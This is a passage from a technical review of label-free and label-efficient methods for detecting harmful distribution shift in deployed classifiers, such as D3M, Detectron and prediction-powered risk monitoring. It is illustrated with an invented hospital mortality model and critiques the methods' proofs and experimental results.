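The bound can fail even when all these conditions hold. Suppose the hospital's model has five accurate alternatives. All five disagree with it about the same 8% of old patients, but each disagrees with it about a different 8% of new patients. If one alternative is right about every patient, the model's error rate is 8% in both periods, and no alternative disagrees with it more often than before.

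In a batch of 100 old patients, the maximum disagreement exceeds 13 patients 2.8% of the time and exceeds 12 more than 5% of the time, so the alarm threshold is 13. In a batch of new patients, each alternative has its own 2.8% chance of exceeding 13, and the chance that at least one does is about 14%, almost three times the 5% limit. More training data would not reduce this chance. The proof derives an upper limit on the alarm threshold and then mistakenly uses it as a lower limit.

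### Does more disagreement mean more errors?

Nguyen and colleagues define deterioration as any increase in the model's error rate. By that definition, the nursing home causes deterioration, although the hospital tolerates the increase.

D3M can't measure the error rate, so the theory must link errors to disagreement. It is straightforward to show that deterioration increases disagreement with at least one accurate alternative if the rule that determines outcomes hasn't changed and belongs to the class of models. That rule is then a perfectly accurate alternative, and the deployed model disagrees with the rule more whenever it makes more errors.

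The monitor also requires the converse, that more disagreement implies more errors. By the paper's lemma, this holds if the disagreement gap is at least 2(κ + ε). The disagreement gap is how much more often an alternative model disagrees with the deployed model on new cases than on old ones. Here ε is the error rate on old cases, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any event.

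However, "the two models disagree" is itself an event, so its probability can't change by more than the total variation distance. The lemma therefore requires

2(κ + ε) ≤ gap ≤ κ,

which is impossible unless κ and ε are both zero, and in that case the inputs haven't changed. If the hospital records only whether patients are older or younger, the distance for the nursing home is 30 percentage points. With an 8% error rate, the lemma requires a gap of at least 76 points, but no gap can exceed 30.

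The paper's formula for the largest gap confirms this, since it equals the total variation distance minus a nonnegative quantity. More careful arithmetic doesn't fix the argument either, because the alternative would then have to disagree about more than κ + 2ε of the new cases, and it can disagree about at most κ + 2ε.

The lemma therefore does not show that a real shift which increases disagreement also increases errors, because the alternative model may be the one that is wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perfect classifier that remains perfect when the data move to a new region. Another classifier can fit the old data equally well but disagree with the first in the new region, which triggers a false alarm.

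Something similar could happen if the hospital began to admit children. Suppose children make up a fifth of new patients, and the model, trained only on adults, correctly predicts survival for 99% of them. The overall error rate falls from 8% to 6.6%. But another model that is just as accurate on adults could predict death for every child. The idealised D3M would find that model and raise an alarm, even though the original model's error rate has fallen.

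D3M can also miss deterioration, because the largest disagreement on old cases and the largest on new cases may come from different alternatives. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 8% of old patients and an equally accurate alternative is wrong on a different 8%, so they disagree on 16%. Then the population changes and the deployed model's error rate rises to 14%. If no accurate alternative disagrees with it on more than 16% of the new patients, the largest disagreement hasn't risen. Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of detection is then only on the order of α, however much training data there is, so with α = 5%, D3M would do little better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

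They recommend deploying a more accurate model, which leaves less room for disagreement on old cases. Their formula for the number of new cases needed gives an answer only if the disagreement gap is more than twice the model's error rate. For the hospital, that is a gap of more than 16 percentage points.

### How often D3M and Detectron detect harmful shifts

Since the theory offers so little assurance, the case for D3M rests on experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three public datasets in which models are known to do worse on the new data:

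- **Heart disease:** they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California.
- **Photographs:** they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and tested on a newer set that other researchers had collected in a similar way.
- **Tissue slides:** they trained on lymph node images from three hospitals and tested on images from another.

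The table gives the share of batches in which each method detected the shift. For D3M, it also gives the standard deviation across ten runs, in percentage points. The entropy version of Detectron measures how uncertain the combined models are instead of counting disagreements. The last column gives the best result from the other methods, which include drift tests and tests based on the model's uncertainty.

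| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% ± 19 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 25% ± 28 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% ± 33 | 82% | 100% | 98% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% ± 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| Photographs | 20 | 45% ± 10 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% ± 12 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
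| Tissue slides | 10 | 89% ± 20 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Tissue slides | 20 | 93% ± 5 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 99% ± 2 | 96% | 100% | 89% |

D3M usually performed worse than Detectron, and its results on heart disease varied widely between runs. With batches of 200, it detected the shift at least 99% of the time on all three datasets. The invented hospital would need two days to collect a batch that size.

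The comparison also favors D3M more than it appears to. Nguyen and colleagues ran D3M with a 10% false alarm limit, but their figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported for a 5% limit. A looser limit makes detection easier. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which was the strongest method overall.

They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected these shifts. Some training runs had a false alarm rate above 10% on unchanged data, so they repeated the training until they had ten runs below that limit. A hospital could also check the false alarm rate on held-out patients before deployment, but it couldn't tune the settings to a shift that hasn't happened yet.

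All three shifts were harmful, so they provide no evidence about false alarms under benign shifts. That evidence comes from the real hospital data described in the first section. The model lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M's alarm rate for those periods stayed low in batches of 200 at the 5% level, while the other methods raised more alarms.

In the harmful case, patients over 85 replaced some or all of the test patients aged 18 to 52. The death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. D3M and all the other methods detected the change, so this experiment doesn't show that D3M has an advantage over drift detection. The only evidence that D3M can ignore harmless changes is therefore a single series of half-yearly data from one group of hospitals.

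### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues adapt the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needs labels. They replace the true errors with a second model's predictions of how large the deployed model's errors will be.

Suppose the hospital measures error as the distance between the model's score and the outcome, counting survival as 0 and death as 1. It calls an error high if the distance is above 0.25. The method works as follows:

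1. Train the error predictor on labelled cases that the deployed model didn't train on.
2. On further labelled cases, choose cut-offs for true and predicted error. Among the cases whose predicted error is above its cut-off, no more than 20% may have a low true error. Within that limit, the selected cases should include as many of the high errors as possible.
3. After deployment, track the share of cases that the error predictor selects.
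4. Subtract the share of cases at launch that it selected by mistake. What remains is an estimated minimum for the current share of high errors.
5. Raise an alarm if a lower confidence bound on this minimum exceeds an upper bound on the launch share of high errors plus a tolerance.

Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients at launch had high errors. The error predictor selected 18% of all launch patients, made up of 15% with high errors and 3% with low errors. If it now selects 26%, the estimated minimum share of patients with high errors is 26 − 3 = 23%. This exceeds the 20% at launch, so with no tolerance and enough data, the monitor raises an alarm.

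The subtraction is valid only under the assumption that the average share of false discoveries since launch never exceeds their share at launch, which is 3% in the example. False discoveries are cases that the predictor selects although their true error is low. If their share rose to 11% while high errors stayed at 20%, the predictor would still select 26% and the alarm would be false. The hospital can't check the assumption without labels, because it sees 26% whether false discoveries or high errors have increased.

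When the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chosen limit, however often the hospital checks. In the paper's experiments, the assumption failed about half the time. The violation was often below 1 percentage point, and Amoukou and colleagues argue that a violation this small has little effect. However, they measured it only at the end of each run, and the assumption has to hold throughout.

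How much a small violation matters depends on the version of the test. The version above is cautious because it ignores high errors that the predictor misses. In the example, these are 5% of patients, so an extra 1% of false discoveries wouldn't cause a false alarm. A more sensitive version compares the 23% with 15%, the share of patients at launch who were both selected and had high errors. In that version, only the margins of error in the confidence bounds protect against a false alarm.

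The sensitive version, which the main experiments use, also tests a different hypothesis, namely that the share of all cases that are both selected and high-error hasn't risen. Suppose that share rises from 15% to 20% while the share of all cases that are high-error but missed by the predictor falls from 5% to zero. An alarm would then be correct for this test, although the total share of high errors stays at 20%.

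In the first large experiment, Amoukou and colleagues used data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed many cases of one kind from the training data, such as those with high values of one input, and reintroduced them after deployment. A shift counted as harmful if the test would have raised an alarm with the true errors. The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, but the sensitive version still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that used the predicted errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

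The second experiment used natural differences between US states and years. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on data from elsewhere and from later years.

| US census data | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive version | 48% | 1.9% |
| Predicted errors used directly | 1% | 19% |

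The cautious version, whose guarantee concerns all of the model's high errors, had an even lower share of false alarms, 0.4%. But it detected far fewer harmful shifts, and none on the house price data.

The guarantee limits the false alarm rate among runs without a harmful shift, not the share of alarms that are false. If a monitor raised 100 alarms in 1,000 runs and two were false, 2% of its alarms would be false. But if only ten of the 1,000 runs had no harmful shift, the false alarm rate among those ten would be 20%.

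Amoukou and colleagues also compared the sensitive version of the sequential test with Detectron on the health data. The first 1,300 cases after deployment had no shift, so every alarm on a batch of 100 or 1,000 cases was false. Detectron raised an alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 (66%) and 1,493 of 1,700 batches of 1,000 (88%). A correctly calibrated test at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about 85 of 1,700. The calibration in this experiment was probably faulty, since an unchanged batch should look like the ones used to set the threshold. On larger batches, which contained shifts, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. The sequential test detected 40% to 74% of the harmful shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false.

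### Estimating errors from confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation estimates the error rate instead of raising an alarm. Suppose the hospital reads the model's scores as probabilities of death, and the scores of today's 12 flagged patients add up to 7. It then expects seven of them to die and five to be false positives. If the scores of the 88 other patients add up to 3, it also expects three missed deaths. The hospital therefore has an estimated error rate of 8% on the day of admission.

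The scores have to be calibrated, which here means that 40% of patients with a score of 0.40 die. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that average confidence is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy and converges to the true value as cases accumulate. In the paper's simulations, the error of the estimate often grew in proportion to the calibration error.

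A score can lose its calibration even under covariate shift. Suppose half of the original patients with a score of 0.30 are younger, with a 20% risk of death, and the other half are older, with a 40% risk. The score is right on average. With the nursing home's weights of 0.5 for younger patients and 1.75 for older ones, older patients make up 78% of this group, and the average risk is 36%.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called PAPE. It weights the old labelled cases to match the new inputs, as weighted conformal prediction does, and uses them to recalibrate the model's scores. They tested it on US census data with 959 combinations of datasets and models, estimating performance in batches of 2,000 cases. PAPE was more accurate overall than the methods they compared it with.

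They also prove that for measures such as accuracy, the expected estimate differs from the true value by no more than the average calibration error on the new data. If the hospital knew that the calibration error was at most 2 percentage points, it could raise an alarm when the estimated error rate exceeded 15%, plus a margin for chance, and be confident that the true rate was above its 13% limit. But measuring calibration on the new patients requires their outcomes.

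Under concept shift, the estimate can be badly wrong. After the new drug arrives, the hospital would still estimate five false positives a day when the actual number is 11. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses the method to assess classifiers, warns that it may underestimate changes in performance and reports lower accuracy in preliminary tests on other data with concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that a model's confidence may stay high when its predictions are no longer correct, and that estimates can remain reliable when the data change gradually and smoothly, but not when they change abruptly.

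## Can a few late labels be combined with many unlabelled cases?

After the new drug arrives, the hospital's confidence-based estimate of the error rate stays at 8%, while the true rate is 14%. If the hospital knew the outcomes of even a few new patients, it could estimate this gap and correct the 8% figure. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general method with valid confidence intervals.

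### Guess, then correct

Suppose the hospital can learn outcomes only by phone. Once the 14 days have passed for all of a month's 3,000 admissions, its nurses trace 300 of the patients, chosen at random. The hospital also has a guesser, meaning any model that estimates the loss on a case without its label. Here the guesser is a second model that predicts who will die. The guessed loss is 1 if the two models disagree about a patient and 0 if they agree.

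The prediction-powered estimate of the risk is

(1/N) × Σ gⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Lᵢ − gᵢ),

where g is the guessed loss and L the true loss. The first sum covers the N = 2,700 untraced patients and the second covers the n = 300 traced ones.

After the drug arrives, the guesser still estimates an error rate of 8%, or 24 errors among the 300 traced patients. The nurses find 42 errors, so the correction is (42 − 24)/300, or 6 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 14%.

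The estimate is unbiased for any guesser, because the average guess has the same expected value in both groups and cancels out. If a guesser marked every prediction as an error, for example, the first term would be 100%, the correction would be −86 points, and the estimate would again be 14%.

A bad guesser can still cost precision. With large samples, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

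1.96 × √(Var(L − g)/n + Var(g)/N).

The table shows the standard error, which is the square root in this formula, for an error rate of 8%.

| Guesser | Standard error | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| None (300 labels alone) | 1.57 points | – |
| Marks 8 in 100 patients, 6 of them correctly | 1.27 points | 1.13 points |
| Marks 8 in 100 patients at random | 2.28 points | 1.57 points |
| Marks everybody | 1.57 points | 1.57 points |

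With the good predictor, 300 labels are as informative as about 460. With the random predictor, they are only as informative as about 140, because its errors add noise to the correction. A predictor that marks everyone does no harm, because a constant error cancels exactly.

The last column uses an improvement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, who multiply every guess by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate and a weight of 0 ignores the guesser. The best weight is

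λ = Cov(L, g) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(g)),

which is about 0.66 for the good guesser and 0 for the random one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the guesser is biased. When the hospital estimates the weight from the same labels, the guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

The original paper on prediction-powered inference found that, across six applications, the method needed 15% to 60% fewer labels than the classical method to reach a statistically significant result. For example, it needed 189 labelled galaxies instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Confidence intervals that treated the model's predictions as true labels missed the correct value in every application.

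### Which patients the nurses trace

The method requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. The model that guesses outcomes must also be independent of the labels used to correct its guesses. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) allows an alternative called cross-fitting, in which each case's guess comes from a model trained without that case's outcome.

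The estimate can be wrong if the traced patients aren't representative. In the earlier nursing home example, frail residents make up half of all patients, and the model errs on 20% of them and 8% of the others, which is 14% overall. Suppose the guesser assigns each patient the old error rate for their age group, so its average guess is 11%. If the nurses trace patients at random, they find 3 percentage points more errors than the guesser predicted, and the estimate is 14%. If the nursing home never answers the phone, they trace only the other patients, for whom the guesses are right. The correction is then zero and the estimate stays at 11%, however many patients they trace.

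If the hospital knows each patient's chance of being traced, and no chance is zero, inverse probability weighting can correct for unequal chances.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built this estimate into the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They kept the null hypothesis that the running risk never exceeds the launch risk plus a tolerance, and the same rule for raising an alarm, but used prediction-powered estimates for both bounds. In each round, the monitor collects at least one labelled case and a larger number of unlabelled ones, then updates the lower bound on the running risk.

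As in the original test, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, the sum of the error allowances for the launch bound and the lower bounds.

Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free because it assumes nothing about the guesser's accuracy or how the data change between rounds. But it requires the labelled and unlabelled cases within each round to be independent draws from the same distribution. Each round's weight must also be chosen using only data from earlier rounds. Otherwise, it could be chosen to make the current round's estimate as high as possible.

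The guesses reduce the variance of the estimate but widen its range. A loss lies between 0 and 1, but with a weight of 1, a round's estimate can lie anywhere from −1 to 2. The lower bound has to account for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues find that guesses therefore speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to offset it.

In the experiments, each round had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the false alarm limit was usually 25%. The first test added increasing noise to photographs. The running risk crossed its limit at round 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about round 760, and the version that used only labels raised one at about round 800. A label-free monitor, similar to the one with an error predictor in the previous section, raised no alarm during the test.

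The deployed model can also be used to guess the missing labels, but not with a simple right-or-wrong loss, because its guesses would always match its own predictions. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss based on the model's confidence, which made the alarm come earlier, at about round 760 rather than 790.

In another test, a language model answered questions that became harder from round 200, and its running risk crossed the limit at round 280. The monitor that used only labels raised an alarm at about round 530. With guesses, the time depended on the guesser:

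| Guesser | Fixed weight of 1 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best guesser shortened the wait after the crossing from about 250 rounds to 170, while the weakest one with a fixed weight gave almost no benefit. The measured false alarm rate stayed below its target throughout. A hospital that wanted a 5% limit instead of 25% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

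Suppose the invented hospital could trace only ten patients a day when the error rate jumped to 20%. The 391 labels that the betting test needed would take 39 days to collect instead of four. If the guesser marked 20 in 100 patients, 15 of them correctly, it would reduce the variance by about 43%. That would cut the 39 days to a little over three weeks at best, before allowing for the wider range. Either way, the labels would still arrive 14 days late.

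### When every recent label is missing

Tracing ten patients a day gives the hospital few labels, but they come from the same days as the unlabelled patients. Delay creates a harder problem, because none of the 1,400 most recent patients has a complete label. The correction then has to come from earlier patients, and the estimate is wrong by

(old average of L − g) − (new average of L − g).

This difference is zero only if the guesser's average error hasn't changed. By the evening of 14 June, all the pending patients have had access to the new drug, while the latest 1,000 patients with complete labels were admitted before it arrived. With the good guesser from the first table, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.1% to 9.9%, but the true rate is 14%. Adding more patients to both groups would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

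*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) also points out that prediction-powered inference can't be applied directly to a medical study with no outcomes from the target population. Zhang and colleagues offer a version for labels that arrive only every few rounds, but it uses a label-free bound in the rounds between. Its false alarm guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the guesser's mistakes that the monitor can't check in those rounds.

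Old labels can still be useful if the type of shift is known. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used 421,238 labelled images from 2013 to estimate how much plankton an underwater camera had recorded in 2014. They assumed label shift because the proportion of plankton had changed. The resulting interval contained the count from the hand-labelled 2014 images. The drug violates that assumption because it changes which patients die as well as how many.

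### Evidence from patients who are still waiting

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) points out that the delay itself carries information, since a patient who has not had an event by a certain time may be less likely ever to have one. For example, if one of the hospital's pending patients had a 42% risk of death at admission, and deaths are spread evenly over the two weeks, the patient's risk after surviving seven days is 0.21/0.79, or about 27%.

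Early deaths can therefore reveal the drug's effect before any cohort matures. Among flagged patients admitted from 1 to 7 June, the hospital would normally expect about 14 deaths by 8 June, but with the drug it would expect two. A count that low would be very unlikely by chance, so the hospital would have strong evidence of a change a week before the first complete labels. But it would have to assume that the timing of deaths hadn't changed. If the drug only postponed deaths from the first week to the second, the early count would be just as low, although the model's flags would be as accurate as before.

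*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* lists this kind of extrapolation among seven types of proxy evidence for the waiting period. The others are changes in the model's scores, changes in the inputs, the model's uncertainty, disagreement between models, operational signals such as complaints, and substitute labels from other sources. The paper combines the evidence into a score:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P).

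C is the share of decisions with known outcomes, and F measures how recent those outcomes are. R is the model's reliability, and P measures how well the labelled data represent current cases. Until labels arrive, R and P come from proxies. The factor A lowers the score further if C or R falls below a minimum. A score below 0.5 means the evidence is insufficient.

These weights are for fraud detection, where F falls by about 2% per day of label age. At that rate, the hospital's matured cohort would already have an F of 0.69.

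The paper tested three of the proxies (scores, inputs and uncertainty) on 590,540 online transactions, divided into a reference month and five later ones. It reports the following detection rates for artificial changes:

| Change | Months detected |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

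In the last month of the third test, the proxy score was 0.294, the same as it would have been if nothing had changed, while the score calculated from the true labels was 0.008.

The successes are also less impressive than they look. The test counted a change as detected if the score was more than 0.05 below the score for the same month without the change, a score that a live operator would never have. In the first month, the test counted the lower score as a detection even though the added noise did no measurable harm to the model's accuracy.

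The proposal has no formal error bound. It compares the score with fixed cut-offs and leaves control of false alarms to future work. In the run without artificial changes, the proxy score fell below 0.5 in the last two months, mainly because the labels were old and incomplete. According to the paper, this drop is correct, since the score measures the quality of the evidence and not whether the model has deteriorated.

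### Fast-tracked labels

When proxies disagree, the paper recommends fast-tracking labels for a sample of recent decisions. It also suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days instead of waiting 120 to 180 days for payment labels to mature, but says this interval needs testing in other fields.

Fast-tracking can shorten administrative delays, but it can't provide a label before the outcome has happened, so it can't help the invented hospital, which already has every label on day 14. Suppose instead that the hospital's records took 60 days to complete, but nurses could check ten randomly chosen patients from each day's admissions as soon as their 14 days were up. After a change on 1 June, the hospital would have 100 new labels by 24 June, while the first complete records wouldn't arrive until 31 July.

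A small sample can quickly reveal an error rate far above the limit, but not one just above it. If those 100 patients included 20 errors, the hospital could conclude that the error rate was above its 13% limit, because a model with a 13% error rate would make at least 20 errors only about 3% of the time. Fourteen errors, the number expected after the new drug, would suggest a rise from 8% but couldn't show that the rate was above 13%.

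The hospital could also use the 100 labels to correct the guesses for all 1,000 patients admitted in those ten days. The correction would then come from the right period, and the usual confidence interval would apply. The hospital can give more informative cases a higher chance of selection and weight the labels to correct for the unequal chances. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a version that updates these chances as labels come in.

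When the probability of selecting each case for labelling is unknown, the selection can do more harm than having few labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, studied how to choose between prediction rules using a few labels. They found that periodic checks with fresh labels showed when older evidence was out of date, but that more labels can make a wrong choice more certain if the selection is biased.

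Suppose a new model's error rate is 2 percentage points lower than the old one's across all patients, but 1 point higher among the patients the nurses reach. If exactly one of the models is wrong for 9% of patients, the hospital would pick the worse model about 63% of the time with 100 labels and 85% of the time with 1,000.

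## How do the false positive guarantees compare?

Suppose the hospital runs six of these methods and sets each to 5%. Calibration and online risk control apply that limit to the model's false positives, here meaning survivors whom the model flags. The monitors apply it to false alarms, but they differ in what makes an alarm false and in how many tests the limit covers.

| Method | What counts as a false positive | What the limit covers | Main assumptions | Labels needed | Under concept shift |
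|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matured-cohort calibration | A survivor whom the model flags | The next survivor, averaged over possible calibration sets | Past and new patients are exchangeable | Every outcome in a past cohort | No guarantee until the cohort contains only patients from after the change |
| Online risk control | A survivor whom the model flags | The average over a long run | Delays have a maximum, and the most cautious setting can't fail | Every outcome, eventually | The average still holds, but single weeks can be far above it |
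| Labelled sequential test | An alarm while the risk is within tolerance | The whole deployment | Cases are independent, and the timing of labels is unrelated to errors | Outcomes of new patients | The limit holds, and a large enough rise in risk leads to an alarm |
| Drift test | An alarm while the inputs are unchanged | One batch | Unchanged cases are exchangeable with old ones | None | Alarms are no more likely than before |
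| Disagreement monitoring | An alarm while the inputs are unchanged | One batch | Unchanged cases are exchangeable with old ones | Old outcomes, for training | Alarms are no more likely than before |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | An alarm while the risk is within tolerance | The whole deployment | In each round, labelled and unlabelled cases come from one distribution | At least one new outcome per round | As for the labelled test, but with fewer labels |

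The table lists a narrower guarantee for disagreement monitoring than Nguyen and colleagues claim. Their theorem also covers some changes in the inputs, but its proof has a gap, so it is safer to read their 5% as the alarm rate on unchanged data only.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library, GLIDE, whose prediction-powered monitor has a weaker guarantee. It can check a weekly slice of cases with the same false positive limit for the whole deployment, but that limit is only approximate because it relies on each batch having enough human labels for its estimate to follow a roughly normal distribution. Ten labels a day would give the hospital about one error per daily batch, which is too few for this approximation. Zhang and colleagues' method is valid even with one label per round.

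### What a 5% limit allows in a year

The hospital sees about 32,850 survivors a year, so calibration with a 5% limit allows about 1,640 false positives on average. Online risk control allows up to about 2,920 in its first year, because the late labels add 3.9 percentage points to its bound.

If the inputs never change, a weekly drift test at 5% gives an expected 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. If the weeks are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. With an anytime-valid test at 5%, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether the hospital runs it for one year or ten.

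The 2.6 doesn't depend on how the weeks are related, but the 93% does. Weekly tests usually share one reference sample, and if that sample is unusual, false alarms tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, the hospital would have a 5% chance of 52 false alarms and a 95% chance of none.

To get the chance of any false alarm in a year down to 5%, the hospital would have to run each weekly test at a significance level of about 0.1%. Detectron can't do this as designed because it compares each new batch with 100 old ones, which makes its smallest possible p-value about 1%. D3M has 1,000 reference values, so a 0.1% cut-off would depend almost entirely on the largest one or two. The hospital would also need a new false alarm allowance for the second year.

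Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 daily checks on US census data with 14 inputs and no drift. With the usual cut-off of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on 29 days with 100 cases and on fewer than two days with 200. For 100 cases, the 3% false alarm rate calculated earlier for a single input would lead to an alarm on only about a third of days across 14 inputs, so the approximation behind that rate must fail badly for some of these inputs.

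At the 5% level, the three statistical tests in the study raised false alarms on an average of fewer than one day in 30, although that level allows 1.5 days. Singh concludes that dividing the 5% among the inputs greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without this correction. A low count can also mean that a test is insensitive. The test based on maximum mean discrepancy rarely raised a false alarm, but it almost never detected a real change in people's ages either.

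### Three events at the hospital

Each of these events begins on 1 June, which is also the first day of monitoring:

- **Older patients:** the nursing home opens, and the error rate rises from 8% to 11%, within the limit of 13%.
- **Intensive care transfers:** a nearby hospital closes, and half of all admissions are now patients transferred from intensive care, whom the model has almost never seen. It errs on 32% of them, so the overall error rate is 20%.
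- **New drug:** the inputs stay the same, but six of the ten patients who would have died each day now live, and the error rate is 14%.

Suppose the hospital limits false alarms to 5% and false positives to 6% of survivors, which lets it keep its threshold of 0.30. Outcomes arrive after 14 days. The labelled sequential test receives all of them, while the prediction-powered monitor receives ten chosen at random from each day of admissions. In the table, T marks a statement that follows from a theorem and E marks an estimate for this invented example.

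| Method | Older patients | Intensive care transfers | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matured-cohort calibration | False positives rise to 8.0% of survivors at once (E) | They rise to 18.1% (E) | They rise to 11.5% (E) |
| Online risk control | At most 9.9% over the first year (T) | At most 9.9% over the first year (T) | At most 9.9% over the first year (T) |
| Labelled sequential test | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm (T) | Alarm around 18 June (E) | Probably no alarm (E) |
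| Drift test | Alarm on 1 June (E) | Alarm on 1 June (E) | Same alarm rate as before (T) |
| Disagreement monitoring | No guarantee either way | Alarm likely but not guaranteed (E) | Same alarm rate as before (T) |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm (T) | Alarm around 7 July at best (E) | Probably no alarm (E) |

The 8.0% figure is based on the assumptions that the model misses 30% of deaths in both age groups and that wrong flags make up the same share of its errors in each group. The 18.1% figure is based on the assumptions that 35 of the 50 daily transfers survive and that the model flags 12 of those 35. After the drug arrives, the model wrongly flags 11 of 96 survivors a day.

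The nursing home counts as a benign change for the monitors because the error rate stays within tolerance, but it pushes false positives above the hospital's 6% limit. Calibration itself raises no alarm. Its average guarantee applies again only from 24 June, when the calibration set contains only patients from after the change.

The hospital doesn't have to wait that long for the older patients. Their arrival is a covariate shift, so on 1 June the hospital can weight its old labels by patient age. Weighting can't help with the transfers, because the calibration set contains almost none, or with the drug, because it leaves every weight at 1.

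The online risk control bound from *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* holds through all three events, but it covers the whole year and guarantees little about June alone.

The labelled test will probably miss the drug because its alarm line is 14.9%. Against a fixed limit of 13%, it would raise an alarm in late August, while the prediction-powered monitor, with a tenth of the labels, would take more than a year. If the hospital had every outcome, the two methods would be equivalent, because there would be no unlabelled patients from the same days for the guesses to help with.

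Starting the monitors on the day of the change favours the labelled methods. If the transfers began after a normal year, the weighted sum of daily gamblers described earlier would raise its alarm around 1 July instead of 18 June.

### Experiments with both kinds of monitor

Few experiments vary the label delay while running monitors with and without labels on the same data. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, come closest. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition, then built a simulator from the same survey. Over 20 steps, they weakened the link between saying that mental illness interfered with work and seeking treatment. This is a pure concept shift, because the simulated answers to the other questions keep the same distribution.

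Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 78% to about 69%. The labelled detector raised an alarm when precision was more than 5 percentage points below its starting value.

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6 |
| One week | Step 10 |
| One month | None within 20 steps |
| One year | None within 20 steps |

Each step represents about 1.7 days, so the one-week delay postponed the alarm by about a week. The longer delays produced no alarm because the simulation lasts little more than a month.

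The monitors without labels gave no useful warning. One measured how well a summary of the old inputs could reconstruct the new ones, and it never raised an alarm. Another raised an alarm whenever the distribution of any input differed from the reference by more than a fixed amount. It did so at 14 of the 21 steps checked, starting at step 2, when precision was still 78%. These alarms were unrelated to the change in outcomes, and Lafrance and colleagues attribute them to sampling noise. Noise may not fully explain them, because the p-value for age was below 0.23 at every step, which suggests that the reference sample's ages differed slightly from the simulated ones.

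The labelled detector had no formal error limit. With 500 cases per step, a drop of 5 points would occur by chance in roughly 8% of checks. After its first alarm, the detector raised no alarms for the next three steps. The experiment therefore shows the effect of delay clearly but doesn't compare methods with equal false alarm rates.

When a change is visible in the inputs, a detector that compares only inputs can do better than one that tracks errors on labelled cases. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, created drift by gradually corrupting the most informative inputs. They varied the typical label delay from 0 to 300 cases and the share of cases that received labels from 5% to 100%. On a simulated dataset of 4,000 cases, ADWIN, which tracks errors, performed well only when the delay was under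 200 cases and more than a quarter of cases had labels. They then switched to a detector that compares only inputs, and describe its detections as prompt and independent of the delay.

Neither experiment includes a benign shift, so neither measures how often the input detectors would raise a needless alarm. A stronger experiment would put benign and harmful shifts in the same stream, vary the label delay, and give both kinds of monitor the same yearly limit on false alarms.

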